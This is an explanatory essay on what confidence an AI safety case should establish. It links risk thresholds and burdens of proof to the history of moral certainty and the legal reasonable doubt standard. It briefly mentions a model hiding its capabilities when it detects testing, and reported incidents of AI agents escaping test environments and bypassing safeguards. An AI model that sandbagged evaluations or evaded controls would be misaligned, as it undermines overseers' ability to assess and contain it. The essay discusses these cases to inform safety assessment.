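# How much confidence should an AI safety case be required to establish?

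## What a safety case claims and what it means to prove one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and military equipment, usually before a major decision such as whether to build the system or put it into service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal start to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. AI researchers often borrow their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's guidance on the equipment it buys, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), requires a project to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe in one particular use and setting.

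Since 2024, governments and companies have taken up safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. The UK government's AI Security Institute described its research programme in *Safety cases at AISI*, and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies. Nobody has settled how confident a safety case should make its readers before a company may release a model. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) knew of no standard guidelines on how developers should even assess that confidence.

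### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model to the public. The top-level claim of its safety case is the statement that the rest of the document is meant to establish. In this example, the claim is that releasing the model carries less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The claim holds only within a stated scope, such as use through the developer's own service, with its safeguards switched on, for the next twelve months.

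The developer has a good deal of evidence. It has tested whether the model can help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It has reports from a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards or draw out dangerous behaviour. It has also asked outside experts which capabilities would make a model seriously dangerous.

None of this measures a yearly chance of catastrophe, so the developer needs an argument to connect the evidence to the claim. A simple one, which AI researchers call an inability argument, might go as follows. A catastrophe could happen only through certain routes, which the developer lists. Each route requires the model to have certain abilities. The tests show that the model lacks them, and it will not acquire them within the year through cleverer prompting or cheap extra training. If all of these steps hold, and the chance that the developer has overlooked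 a route is small enough, the claim follows.

It is easy to leave out the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, found a published template for a cyberattack safety case in which the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. A reader of such a document can check that the tests took place but cannot check why passing them should mean the model is safe.

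*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and that later ones would need other arguments. Once a model has dangerous abilities, its developer must argue that safeguards keep it from doing serious harm, or that the model can be trusted not to use those abilities harmfully. Such arguments are harder to support, and the need for them is no longer hypothetical. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, described recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

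### Threshold, confidence, burden and evidence

When people disagree about whether the developer has "proved" its model safe, they may be disagreeing about any of four matters.

One is the risk threshold, the highest acceptable probability of the stated harm. In the example it is 1 in 1,000 per year, and it is part of the claim. Choosing it requires a judgement about which risks are worth running, which testing cannot settle. Buhl and colleagues use 1 in 10 million per year in their own illustration, for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which is 10,000 times lower. The Commons committee thought that government, answerable to Parliament, should make such decisions, and it put the lack of any defined thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

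Confidence is how strongly someone is justified in believing the claim, which is separate from any risk level stated in the claim. Two reviewers can agree that 1 in 1,000 is the right threshold while one is 60% sure that the model meets it and the other is 99% sure. The standard of proof is the level of confidence a decision-maker requires before acting.

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence doesn't meet that standard. Suppose the standard is 95% and the reviewers are 80% confident that the claim is true. If the developer carries the burden, the model is not released. If a regulator must instead show that the model is too dangerous, the release goes ahead, because 80% confidence that the model is safe falls far short of showing that.

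Safety engineers normally place the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe the starting assumption as that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Accordingly, the ministry's guidance allows a safety case to conclude that a system is not safe enough. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, has urged American lawmakers to place the same burden on developers of the most advanced models.

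A law can set a threshold for harm without specifying the burden of proof. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a bill under which the US Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Those figures set the level of harm, but not who must convince the judge or how thoroughly. The consultant Mark Neely, writing while the full text was still unpublished, counted the burden of proof among the less visible provisions on which the bill will be "won or lost" (*Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026).

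The last element is the rules on what evidence counts and how much weight it gets. Courts, for instance, have rules on when a jury may hear second-hand testimony. The defence guidance ranks deductive arguments first, because the evidence already contains their conclusion. Inductive arguments, which extend beyond the evidence, come second, and appeals to expert judgement or customary practice come last. ASEMS also gives more weight to evidence about the product than to evidence that its makers followed a good process.

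A frontier model seems unlikely to reach the top of that ranking because its developers do not understand its inner workings well enough to deduce how it will behave. They have to extrapolate from tests and consult experts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for evidence that explains a model's behaviour from its mechanism, but far more of the work it surveys falls under empirical evidence such as testing and red-teaming.

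Feakins and colleagues doubt that tests of a finished model can ever be enough. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that not crashing in testing is only one part of the case. Their view is compatible with the ministry's preference for product evidence, because both groups want a traceable connection between a hazard and the design feature that deals with it. Neither clean test results nor a certificate of good process provides that connection.

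### Two probabilities in one sentence

"We are 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.1%" contains two probabilities. The 0.1% refers to how often a release like this one would end in catastrophe, while the 95% refers to how likely it is that the developer's reasoning has led to a true claim.

In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright drew this distinction for safety-critical software, using the same figure. An engineer may claim that a component will fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the times it has to act. The component's behaviour is uncertain because nobody knows in advance which inputs will make it fail. The assessment is also uncertain, because the test data may be incomplete or an assumption may be wrong. Bloomfield et al. thought engineers had long neglected this second kind of uncertainty, and that more evidence could reduce it but would rarely remove it.

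Barrett and colleagues draw a comparison with weather forecasting. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and 95% of the forecaster's past predictions of sun were correct. That figure describes how reliable the forecaster is and is not part of the forecast.

Different actions also change the two numbers, risk and confidence. A better safeguard lowers the risk, while a better test changes only what reviewers are justified in believing about it. A developer can trade one for the other by making a bolder claim with less support or a more modest one with more.

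Quoting the smaller number alone can badly mislead. Suppose the claim is true with probability 95%, in which case the yearly risk is at most 0.1%. Suppose that if the claim is false, the risk is 2%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then as high as:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195

That is about 1 in 500, nearly twice the threshold, and half of it comes from the possibility that the assessment is wrong. The 2% is an invented figure, and a safety case that supports only the original sentence gives no reason to choose 2% over a higher number. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case, in which failure is certain if the claim is false. Here that gives a 5.1% chance of failure. Few people would expect catastrophe to be certain if the claim were false, but the calculation shows how little a claim of "below 0.1%" guarantees when there is a 5% chance that it is wrong.

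### How evidence changes confidence

In probability theory, the standard way to describe how evidence changes a belief starts with a prior, the probability that someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reviewer who starts out 80% confident in the developer's claim has odds of 4 to 1.

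Now a red team spends two months trying to get catastrophic help out of the model and fails. The reviewer judges that this result had a 90% chance of occurring if the claim is true, and a 30% chance if it is false, since a red team can miss things. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

4 × 3 = 12, or 12 to 1

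Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. The evidence has raised the reviewer's confidence, but not to 95%, which would require odds of 19 to 1.

The reviewer's confidence depends heavily on the 30% chance that a dangerous model would produce a clean result. If the red team was inexperienced, or if the model could tell it was being tested and hid what it could do, a clean result was quite likely even from a dangerous model. If that chance was 60%, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and the reviewer's confidence to about 86%. For this reason, the AI Security Institute holds that failed attempts to find a problem need a separate argument that the people searching were capable and had good reason to try hard.

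The result also depends on the prior. A second reviewer who began at 50% and accepts the original likelihood ratio of 3 ends at only 75%. Researchers disagree widely about how likely severe harm from frontier AI is, so two competent reviewers can read the same test report correctly and still end with very different levels of confidence.

### Two ways to be wrong, and the standards of the law

A developer may release a dangerous AI system or hold back a safe one. If it holds back a safe one, people go without whatever the system would have done for them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI as a whole could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the International AI Safety Report, describes the same dilemma for policymakers, who may inhibit innovation if they act quickly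 on thin evidence and may act too late if they wait for more.

For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard of proof makes a company less likely to release a dangerous system but more likely to hold back a safe one. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Holding back a safe model is the easier error to correct, because the company can release it later. It cannot undo a catastrophe, or recall a model once anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make it work).

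Courts have dealt with this trade-off for much longer than engineers. Common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, set the standard of proof by what is at stake. In most civil disputes, the party with the burden of proof must show that its account is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. American courts require clear and convincing evidence in some more serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, the highest of the three standards. Only the balance of probabilities converts easily into a number (more than 50%).

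A legal doctrine is relevant to an engineering document because verdicts and safety cases both authorize grave acts under uncertainty that nobody can remove. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, call this "the inevitability of uncertainty" in claims about safety. Theologians and lawyers worked on the problem centuries earlier under the name of moral certainty, which means certainty high enough to act on though short of mathematical demonstration.

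## Moral certainty from medieval conscience to Bernoulli, 1400 to 1785

People deciding whether to sign a contract or hang a thief rarely have the kind of proof a geometer has. If it were always wrong to act on an uncertain belief, nobody could act in good conscience.

The medieval theologians who developed the idea of moral certainty started from a remark of Aristotle's. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book I, chapter 3), he wrote that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. He thought it as foolish to demand strict proofs from an orator as to accept merely persuasive reasoning from a mathematician. On this view, ethics doesn't have to meet mathematical standards, but the remark doesn't specify how much certainty is enough for a particular decision.

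Catholics met that question in the confessional, which the historian James Franklin says they regarded as "a miniature court of canon law". Confessors had to judge what their penitents had done and advise them on what they might do next. Actual courts already had a rough answer. Thomas Aquinas held that judges should not reject the certainty that two or three witnesses can provide merely because witnesses are sometimes wrong.

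The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* (2014) explains that before "probable" referred to a number, it described an opinion with respectable support, for example from most people or from the wise. Since the wise disagree, an opinion and its opposite could both be probable. Scholars also spoke of "probable certainty", which a person had after doing their duty to reason as carefully as anyone could expect, even without strong evidence.

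Around 1400 Jean Gerson, the chancellor of the University of Paris, named the idea *certitudo moralis*, or moral certainty. *The Renaissance Conscience* presents Gerson as an adviser of troubled consciences who began a "benevolent" tradition of casuistry, the practice of settling moral questions case by case. His readers included priests who could never be sure they were free enough of sin to say mass. A priest who waited for proof would never say mass again, so Gerson told them that moral certainty was enough.

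This advice was humane, but it did not distinguish whether someone has been careful enough to escape blame from how likely that person is to be right. A careful person with poor evidence may be blameless and still quite likely to be wrong. The difference hardly matters to an anxious priest, but it matters a great deal to a defendant whose careful judge is mistaken.

### Probable opinions and safe ones

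Suppose a merchant wants to sign a contract that may count as usury, which the Church forbids. Most theologians think it does, but a few serious ones think it does not. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at Salamanca, argued that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. Under this view, known as probabilism, the merchant could sign. Tutiorists (from the Latin *tutior*, "safer") would tell him not to, because nobody sins by leaving a doubtful contract alone. Probabiliorists took a middle position and let people follow the permissive opinion only when it was the more probable one.

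Probabilists argued that a law binds only those to whom the lawgiver has made it known, and that a law has not been made known if good scholars seriously doubt it exists. They could add that a consistent tutiorist would have to give up almost everything, since some author objects to nearly any act. In modern legal terms, probabilists put the burden of proof on whoever wants to forbid an act, while tutiorists put it on whoever wants to perform one.

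Probabilism's weak point was how little support it required for an opinion. Many probabilists thought five or six learned and independent theologians were enough, and some accepted a single author of great authority. Blaise Pascal attacked this in the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), in which a Jesuit cheerfully explains the system to an increasingly appalled narrator. The narrator protests that he is not content with the probable and is looking for the sure. Pascal charged that people who wanted permission to do something could keep looking until they found a theologian who would give it.

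Probabilists did not apply their rule to acts that had to succeed, such as giving a sacrament, or to cases that touched another person's established rights. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned the claim that a judge may decide a case on the less probable opinion, but in 1690 Alexander VIII also condemned the strictest form of tutiorism, which forbade people to follow even the most probable opinion. Catholic moralists had thus accepted that the support an act needs depends on who would suffer from a mistake, which some later mathematicians overlooked.

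### Descartes and the English writers

René Descartes used the confessional's concept of moral certainty to defend a scientific theory. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Part IV, article 205, he defined it as certainty sufficient for the conduct of life, even though the belief could, strictly speaking, be false. People who have never visited Rome do not doubt that it is a city in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have deceived them.

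Descartes's second example comes closer to a modern argument from evidence. Someone receives a message in cipher and guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet. The text makes sense when read that way. The guess could still be wrong, because the writer might have used another key to hide a different message. But a wrong key would hardly ever turn a long text into sensible prose, so the reader is morally certain of the guess. Descartes thought his physics deserved the same confidence because a few principles explained a great many observations.

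Descartes ranked metaphysical certainty above moral certainty, and moral certainty above probability. Medieval Roman and Church law had a similar ranking of notorious fact, full proof and partial proof. Descartes had studied law at Poitiers, and Darveau-St-Pierre's *Remarques sur les origines juridiques possibles de la certitude morale chez Descartes* suggests that he borrowed the structure of his ranking from the law.

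In England, John Wilkins, a bishop and a founder of the Royal Society, used moral certainty to defend religion. In *Of the Principles and Duties of Natural Religion* (1675), he distinguished it from the certainty of mathematics and of the senses. It cannot force everyone to agree, he wrote, but it leaves an unprejudiced person no reasonable cause for doubt. The chemist Robert Boyle, writing in the same year on reason and religion, took an example from the criminal courts. One witness to a murder makes the accused's guilt only probable, but the testimony of two equally credible witnesses can amount to a moral certainty, by which Boyle meant enough to justify a death sentence.

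Boyle's reasoning works only if the two witnesses are independent. If they agreed on their story beforehand, the second adds very little to the first.

John Locke argued in Book IV of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that the strength of a person's assent to a claim should depend on how well it fits their own experience and on the testimony for it, including the number of witnesses, their honesty, their skill and their motives. He added that testimony weakens each time someone passes it on. In one of his examples, the Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grows hard enough to bear an elephant, and the king concludes that he is lying. The king was proportioning belief to evidence, as Locke recommended, but all of his experience came from a hot country. Locke did not specify what degree of assent a court needs before it may hang someone.

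### Bernoulli's urn

The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli tried to put a number on moral certainty in *The Art of Conjecturing*, published in 1713, eight years after his death. He treated probability as a fraction of complete certainty and called something morally certain if its probability comes so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference. If 999/1000 of certainty is enough for moral certainty, he wrote, then something with only 1/1000 of certainty is morally impossible.

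Bernoulli argued that because people can rarely have complete certainty, they must treat what is morally certain as if it were absolutely certain. He thought magistrates should set the threshold for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000. A judge would then have a fixed standard and could not favour one side by quietly holding it to a lower one. Bernoulli did not claim to have discovered the right fraction himself.

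A fixed standard is of little use unless somebody can tell when the evidence has met it. A dice player can count the equally likely cases, but nobody can count the diseases that might kill a person or say how much more easily one kills than another. Bernoulli proposed estimating the odds from experience instead. If 200 out of 300 people like Titius died within ten years, then Titius is about twice as likely to die in that time as to survive it. Everyone knew that more observations make such an estimate safer. Bernoulli asked whether they could raise its certainty without limit, or only up to some ceiling, perhaps two-thirds or three-quarters.

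Bernoulli imagined an urn containing 3,000 white tokens and 2,000 black ones. Someone who doesn't know these numbers draws a token, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Bernoulli asked how many draws would make it more than 1,000 times as likely as not that the share of white tokens drawn lies between 58% and 62%. He allowed a range around the true 60% because he saw that an exact match becomes less likely as the draws go on.

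Expanding (30 + 20)ⁿ, where 30 stands for white and 20 for black, gives one term for each possible number of white tokens in n draws. Each term counts the ways of getting that number. The largest term is the one for exactly 60% white, and the terms shrink faster and faster on either side of it. Bernoulli worked out how large n must be for the terms between 58% and 62% to add up to more than 1,000 times the sum of all the others. One side of the range required 24,728 draws and the other 25,550, so he took the larger number.

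More draws can therefore raise the odds without limit. Odds of 10,000 to 1 require 31,258 draws, and odds of 100,000 to 1 require 36,966, so each tenfold increase in the odds takes only 5,708 more. Narrowing the range takes far more, and halving the margin, to between 59% and 61%, requires over 109,000 draws by Bernoulli's method. His method was very conservative, and modern ones need only about 6,500 draws for his original example.

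The calculation starts from an urn whose contents Bernoulli knew and gives the odds that the draws will resemble them. An investigator has only the draws and must infer the contents. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz raised a broader doubt in letters to Bernoulli. According to Bing Sung's introduction to *Translations from James Bernoulli*, Leibniz argued against any method of learning the character of an infinite population from a finite sample. Bernoulli answered some of these objections in the book. When addressing the complaint that new diseases keep appearing, he replied that people should then make new observations, just as they would if someone changed the tokens in the urn. His reply was sensible, but in making it he conceded that the 25,550 draws guarantee nothing once the contents have changed.

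Another of Bernoulli's examples is harder to model as draws from an urn. A notary has signed a contract that may carry a false date. Fewer than one notary in fifty would commit such a fraud, but this one has a terrible reputation, stood to make a large profit, and has certified that a man worth 100 gold pieces lent 10,000. Bernoulli judged the fraud morally certain. He refused to balance the specific evidence against the general honesty of notaries, because the evidence shows that this man is the dishonest one in fifty. This is good reasoning, but the number he attached to it, 999/1000, is only "for example" and does not come from a series of draws. His method for reaching moral certainty applied to drawing tokens, so he had to rely on his own judgment about the notary.

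### Buffon and Condorcet

Bernoulli left magistrates to decide what probability counts as moral certainty, but the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon thought he could infer it from human behaviour. He explained how in a 1777 essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (2010).

Buffon reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, so a chance of death that doesn't worry them must be too small to matter. According to his mortality tables, the odds were 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day. Men of that age are experienced and sensible, and they do not spend the day in fear of dying. Buffon concluded that people should treat any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, and that anything more probable than 9,999 in 10,000 is morally certain.

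In a letter of 1762, Daniel Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, had approved of the principle but not of the number, because the tables include people who are already ill and do worry about dying. He suggested that the risk for a healthy man was nearer 1 in 100,000. Buffon admitted that the true figure might be a little smaller than 1 in 10,000, but he saw no need to go as far as 1 in 100,000 and said the difference hardly affected his conclusions.

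Buffon was equally lenient about evidence. If something with an unknown but constant cause had happened 14 times in a row, he put the odds that it would happen again at 2^14 (16,384) to 1, which is above his threshold for moral certainty. This rule, which doubles the odds with each repetition, is far too generous, because a process that fails once in every 20 trials on average has almost an even chance of getting through 14 trials without a failure.

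The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and reformer, wanted a numerical standard of certainty for criminal courts. In 1771 he wrote to his friend Turgot, the future finance minister, that a trial can give only moral certainty and that one must therefore fix a unit to count as absolute certainty. According to *Condorcet et l'épistémologie juridique* (Bolaños Guerra, 2011), he then proposed using the free unanimity of a given number of enlightened and impartial people. By 1785 he had turned to mortality tables instead. He concluded that a just society must guarantee its citizens a probability of at least 144,767/144,768 (about 0.999993) that a court will not falsely convict them, according to *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (Daston, 2007).

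Condorcet first hoped to use a danger that people accept without thinking about it, such as crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather on a sound ship with a good crew. There were no reliable statistics for the crossing, so he instead used the tiny difference between the risks of dying within a week at two neighbouring ages, such as 39 and 40.

Condorcet meant to use such a figure to design courts. Suppose that each judge is right nine times out of ten, that the judges err independently, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote. Each vote for guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 9, and each vote for innocence divides them by 9. A margin of five votes for guilt gives odds of 59,049 to 1, which is too low. A margin of six gives 531,441 to 1 and passes Condorcet's test. If the judges are right only eight times out of ten, the margin must be nine.

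The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions rarely hold. Judges in the same courtroom hear the same witnesses, so a liar who deceives one judge will probably deceive the others too. Boyle's two witnesses raise the same problem, and setting a stricter number does not solve it.

### Is an ignored risk an acceptable one?

Buffon and Condorcet both reasoned that people may be asked to bear a risk if they already live untroubled with one of the same size. The historian Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, accepted Buffon's observation about how people behave but thought this behavior was the result of "thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death, and asked whether we would be "perfectly easy" if our name were on one of the 10,000 tickets. Most people would not be, though they ignore a risk of the same size in daily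 life.

Buffon's threshold also depends on the period he chose. His daily risk adds up to about 3.5% over a year, and people of 56 do not ignore that, since they make wills and provide for their families. If Buffon had asked about the same man's risk over the coming year instead of the coming day, he would have used the same tables and arrived at a threshold hundreds of times higher, or found no threshold.

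One of Buffon's own observations raises a further difficulty. If a friend leaves a large sum of money with us, we write a note about it the same day in case we die. So we do take account of the chance of sudden death when someone else would bear the loss. Buffon dismissed this by saying that people often do more for others than for themselves. But a judge who convicts is risking somebody else's life and liberty, so the deposit is the relevant case. The number of people exposed also matters. One person may ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, but an official who imposes it on a million people should expect about 100 deaths.

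Condorcet saw part of the problem. According to Daston, he required the comparison risk to be one that people take knowingly and voluntarily, and he ruled out risks that they neglect only because they are "habitual and inevitable". The sea crossing would have met this condition, but the mortality figure that replaced it does not, because turning 40 is not a choice. Daston adds that the method assumes people treat equally small risks alike, and psychologists have found that they don't. Many people, for example, fear flying more than driving.

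A better argument for some such number is that citizens benefit from having criminal courts, and because no court can avoid error entirely, anyone who wants courts has to accept some risk of a false conviction. This justifies a risk above zero, but how far above depends on what would be lost by requiring stricter proof and on who bears the errors, and a mortality table contains neither. The actuarial treatise *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* noted that Buffon and Condorcet had arrived at very different fractions and called the choice arbitrary. It suggested that, at most, a man might find it useful to know what risk his own temperament lets him disregard.

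Jacob Bernoulli's figure of 999 in 1,000 is no less arbitrary than Buffon's. But a magistrate who announced Bernoulli's figure would have had to defend it as a decision, while Buffon presented his as a fact about human nature.

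## Reasonable doubt in the courts and the trouble with defining it, 1770 to today

In the late eighteenth century, judges in English-speaking courts began telling jurors to acquit if they had a reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt. That phrase became the standard for criminal convictions across the common-law world, and the courts never adopted a fraction like Bernoulli's or Condorcet's. Historians still disagree about whom the phrase's first users meant to protect, and judges disagree about whether anyone can usefully explain it.

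### Boston and London

The earliest known use of "reasonable doubt" comes from the trial of eight British soldiers in Boston. On 5 March 1770, an angry crowd confronted a sentry outside the Custom House. Other soldiers came to help him, and in the confusion they fired and killed five people. A jury acquitted their captain, Thomas Preston, after witnesses disagreed about whether he had ordered them to fire. The soldiers then stood trial separately, defended by the future president John Adams.

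*Finding the Original Meaning of American Criminal Procedure Rights* (Jonakait, 2012) quotes the lawyers on both sides and one of the judges. Adams told the jurors, "Where you are doubtful never act." The prosecutor, Robert Treat Paine, replied that they should acquit if the evidence did not convince them "beyond reasonable doubt", but that justice required them to convict if it did. The judge, Peter Oliver, then told them to acquit if they were "in any reasonable doubt" of the soldiers' guilt. The jurors acquitted six of the soldiers and convicted two of manslaughter.

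The phrase may well be older, since few people made transcripts of colonial trials. In London, it first appears in the 1780s, in reports from the Old Bailey, the city's main criminal court. In July 1784 a judge there told the jury trying Richard Corbett for arson that a reasonable doubt "ought to decide in favor of the prisoner".

Under Paine's version, jurors could not convict on weak evidence, but they also could not acquit merely because some doubt remained. Historians disagree mostly about which of these rules mattered more to the people who first used the phrase.

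### Whom was the standard meant to protect?

In 1975 the legal scholar Anthony Morano argued that prosecutors had introduced the reasonable doubt standard to make convictions easier, not to protect defendants, as most people assume. Before the standard, Morano believed, English judges had expected jurors to acquit if they had any doubt at all, even a silly one. But the courts had begun to limit the prosecution's evidence and let defendants present more of their own, which made such doubts harder to overcome. Requiring a doubt to be reasonable helped prosecutors somewhat. On this reading, the standard protected the public against unjustified acquittals. It would also mean that Adams stated the old rule in Boston, Paine proposed a weaker one, and Oliver accepted Paine's.

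The legal historian Steve Sheppard made a similar case to UPI (2003), adding that Adams had objected to the new phrase because it lowered the standard of proof. The lines Jonakait quotes from Adams contain no such objection, and by "doubt" Adams may have meant what Paine meant by "reasonable doubt". Morano's evidence for the older rule was also weaker for the seventeenth century than for the eighteenth. He reported that eighteenth-century judges most often told jurors to acquit if they had any doubt, but he only inferred the seventeenth-century rule from instructions that jurors must have a satisfied conscience.

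Oliver's speech to the jury fits Morano's theory badly, because it is hard to see his use of reasonable doubt as help for the prosecution. Under the law of the time, a soldier who had killed someone had to show that the killing was justified. Oliver told the jurors that 38 witnesses had described a plan to attack the soldiers, and that nobody had proved who shot three of the victims. He mentioned reasonable doubt only after giving them these reasons to acquit everyone. He then said that a reasonable doubt about guilt was enough for an acquittal, even if the self-defence argument failed to persuade them.

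In *What Are the Origins of "Reasonable Doubt"?*, a summary of his 2008 book for the History News Network, the Yale legal historian James Whitman says he thinks the standard was meant to protect the jurors. Christians had long believed that someone who condemned an innocent person to death might be committing a mortal sin. Theologians gave anyone in doubt the tutiorist advice to take the safer course, which for a judge meant refusing to convict. Judges on the Continent could tell themselves that the law was responsible for the death if they followed the correct procedure, but English jurors had to declare the defendant guilty themselves.

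Moralists tried to ease these jurors' worries by distinguishing doubts from scruples. A doubt had a reason behind it and a Christian had to obey it, while a scruple was an irrational fear that a Christian should ignore. In 1785 the philosopher William Paley complained that timid juries were harming the community by refusing to convict if there was the "minutest possibility" of innocence. Whitman argues that judges at the Old Bailey adopted the reasonable doubt formula to reassure such jurors. He tentatively links the timing to American independence, which stopped Britain from sending convicts to the colonies and so made a guilty verdict seem more likely to end in a hanging.

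Whitman's theological evidence is good, but his explanation of the timing is weaker. Gallanis, in *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial*, points out that Britain replaced transportation to America with hard labour on prison ships and in houses of correction, which involved no bloodshed. The trial reports are also a problem, because they were pamphlets for the general public and became much more detailed from 1778, and especially after 1782. Judges may have been using the phrase for years before a reporter wrote it down. Gallanis also asks how a medieval Catholic fear of bloodshed had survived the Reformation.

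The theory fits Boston even less well. Britain was still sending convicts to America in 1770, and religious pressure pushed jurors towards conviction. At an earlier trial that year, people in the courtroom had shouted "Blood requires blood" at the jury. The judges in the soldiers' trial had to explain that God's words to Noah about shedding blood did not override the law of self-defence. Jonakait also looked for a wave of acquittals that might have prompted a new rule. In Pennsylvania, one of the few colonies with usable figures, the conviction rate at trial fell from 76.3% in the 1730s to 67.5% in the 1740s, but it recovered to 71.3% in the 1750s and stayed near that level for the rest of the century.

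Another explanation links the standard to the rise of defence lawyers and holds that it does protect the accused. Lawyers increasingly dominated serious criminal trials in the late eighteenth century, and they developed rules of evidence that helped their clients. The legal historian John Langbein suggested that reasonable doubt might have been part of this change, but said that the sources could not establish how the two were related. Gallanis thinks some connection is probable. The connection cannot be simple, because when Joseph Rickards was tried for murder at the Old Bailey in 1786, the judge told the jury to acquit him if they saw any reasonable doubt, even though he apparently had no lawyer and called no witnesses.

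Shapiro's account in *The Problem of Certainty and the Changing Status of Probable Proofs* relies on a scale of probability that people in several disciplines shared in early modern England, not on a crisis in the courts. They called its highest point a satisfied conscience, moral certainty or proof beyond reasonable doubt. If these were names for the same thing, judges who began to speak of reasonable doubt were neither raising nor lowering the standard. They were telling jurors to expect the strongest proof possible in human affairs, and no more. On this reading, the standard favours neither side, although it protects defendants from guesswork and prosecutors from impossible demands.

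In *Victor v. Nebraska* (1994), the US Supreme Court quoted two early writers who support this account. James Wilson, one of the Court's first justices, said in a 1790 lecture that evidence about facts rises gradually from possibility to probability and then to "the highest degree of moral certainty". In the 1833 edition of his treatise on evidence, Thomas Starkie wrote that proof amounts to moral certainty when it excludes every reasonable doubt.

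Shapiro gives the best explanation of where the phrase "reasonable doubt" came from, though not of why judges began saying it to juries when they did. Whether the new wording made convictions easier depends on how much proof jurors had required before, which almost nobody recorded.

### Shaw's definition

In 1850 a Massachusetts jury tried John Webster, who taught chemistry at Harvard, for the murder of George Parkman. Lemuel Shaw, the state's chief justice, told the jurors that reasonable doubt was a term "probably pretty well understood, but not easily defined". He then gave a definition that American courts copied for more than a century.

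Shaw said that a reasonable doubt exists if the jurors, after comparing all the evidence, do not have "an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty", that the charge is true. A merely possible doubt does not qualify, because everything in human affairs that depends on "moral evidence" (evidence about facts, such as testimony, as opposed to mathematical proof) is open to some imaginary doubt. The prosecution has the burden of proof, and a strong probability "arising from the doctrine of chances" does not meet it. The evidence must convince the understanding and satisfy the reason and judgment of jurors who have to act conscientiously on it.

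Shaw's definition tied reasonable doubt to the older idea of moral certainty, and it ruled out convicting someone merely because guilt was more likely than innocence. However, it used one undefined standard to explain another. Bernoulli had wanted magistrates to say what fraction of certainty was enough, but Shaw gave jurors no figure.

Shaw's definition also combined a description of the jurors' state of mind with a requirement about the evidence. A juror may feel an abiding conviction because the evidence is excellent or because the defendant looks guilty. Shaw guarded against the second by requiring jurors to consider all the evidence and use their reason. Later judges who shortened his definition could easily omit this requirement.

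By the end of the nineteenth century, the US Supreme Court had become sceptical of attempts to explain reasonable doubt. In *Miles v. United States*, a bigamy case from its 1880 term, it said that such attempts "do not usually result in making it any clearer" to jurors. In *Hopt v. Utah* (1887), it added that definitions often create doubts instead of removing them. Yet the Court kept approving instructions that mentioned moral certainty, and in 1902 it called proof to a moral certainty equivalent to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

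### Winship and the choice between errors

The US Constitution does not mention reasonable doubt, but American judges had used the standard for generations when the Supreme Court made it a constitutional requirement in *In re Winship* (1970). The case concerned Samuel Winship, a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's purse. New York law let the juvenile court find against him if he had more likely than not taken the money. The judge found against him but acknowledged that the evidence might not have proved the theft beyond a reasonable doubt, so the choice of standard could have decided the outcome.

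The Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime. Justice Brennan called the standard a prime means of reducing the risk of mistaken convictions. This reason for having the standard today did not depend on what Paine or the Old Bailey judges had intended.

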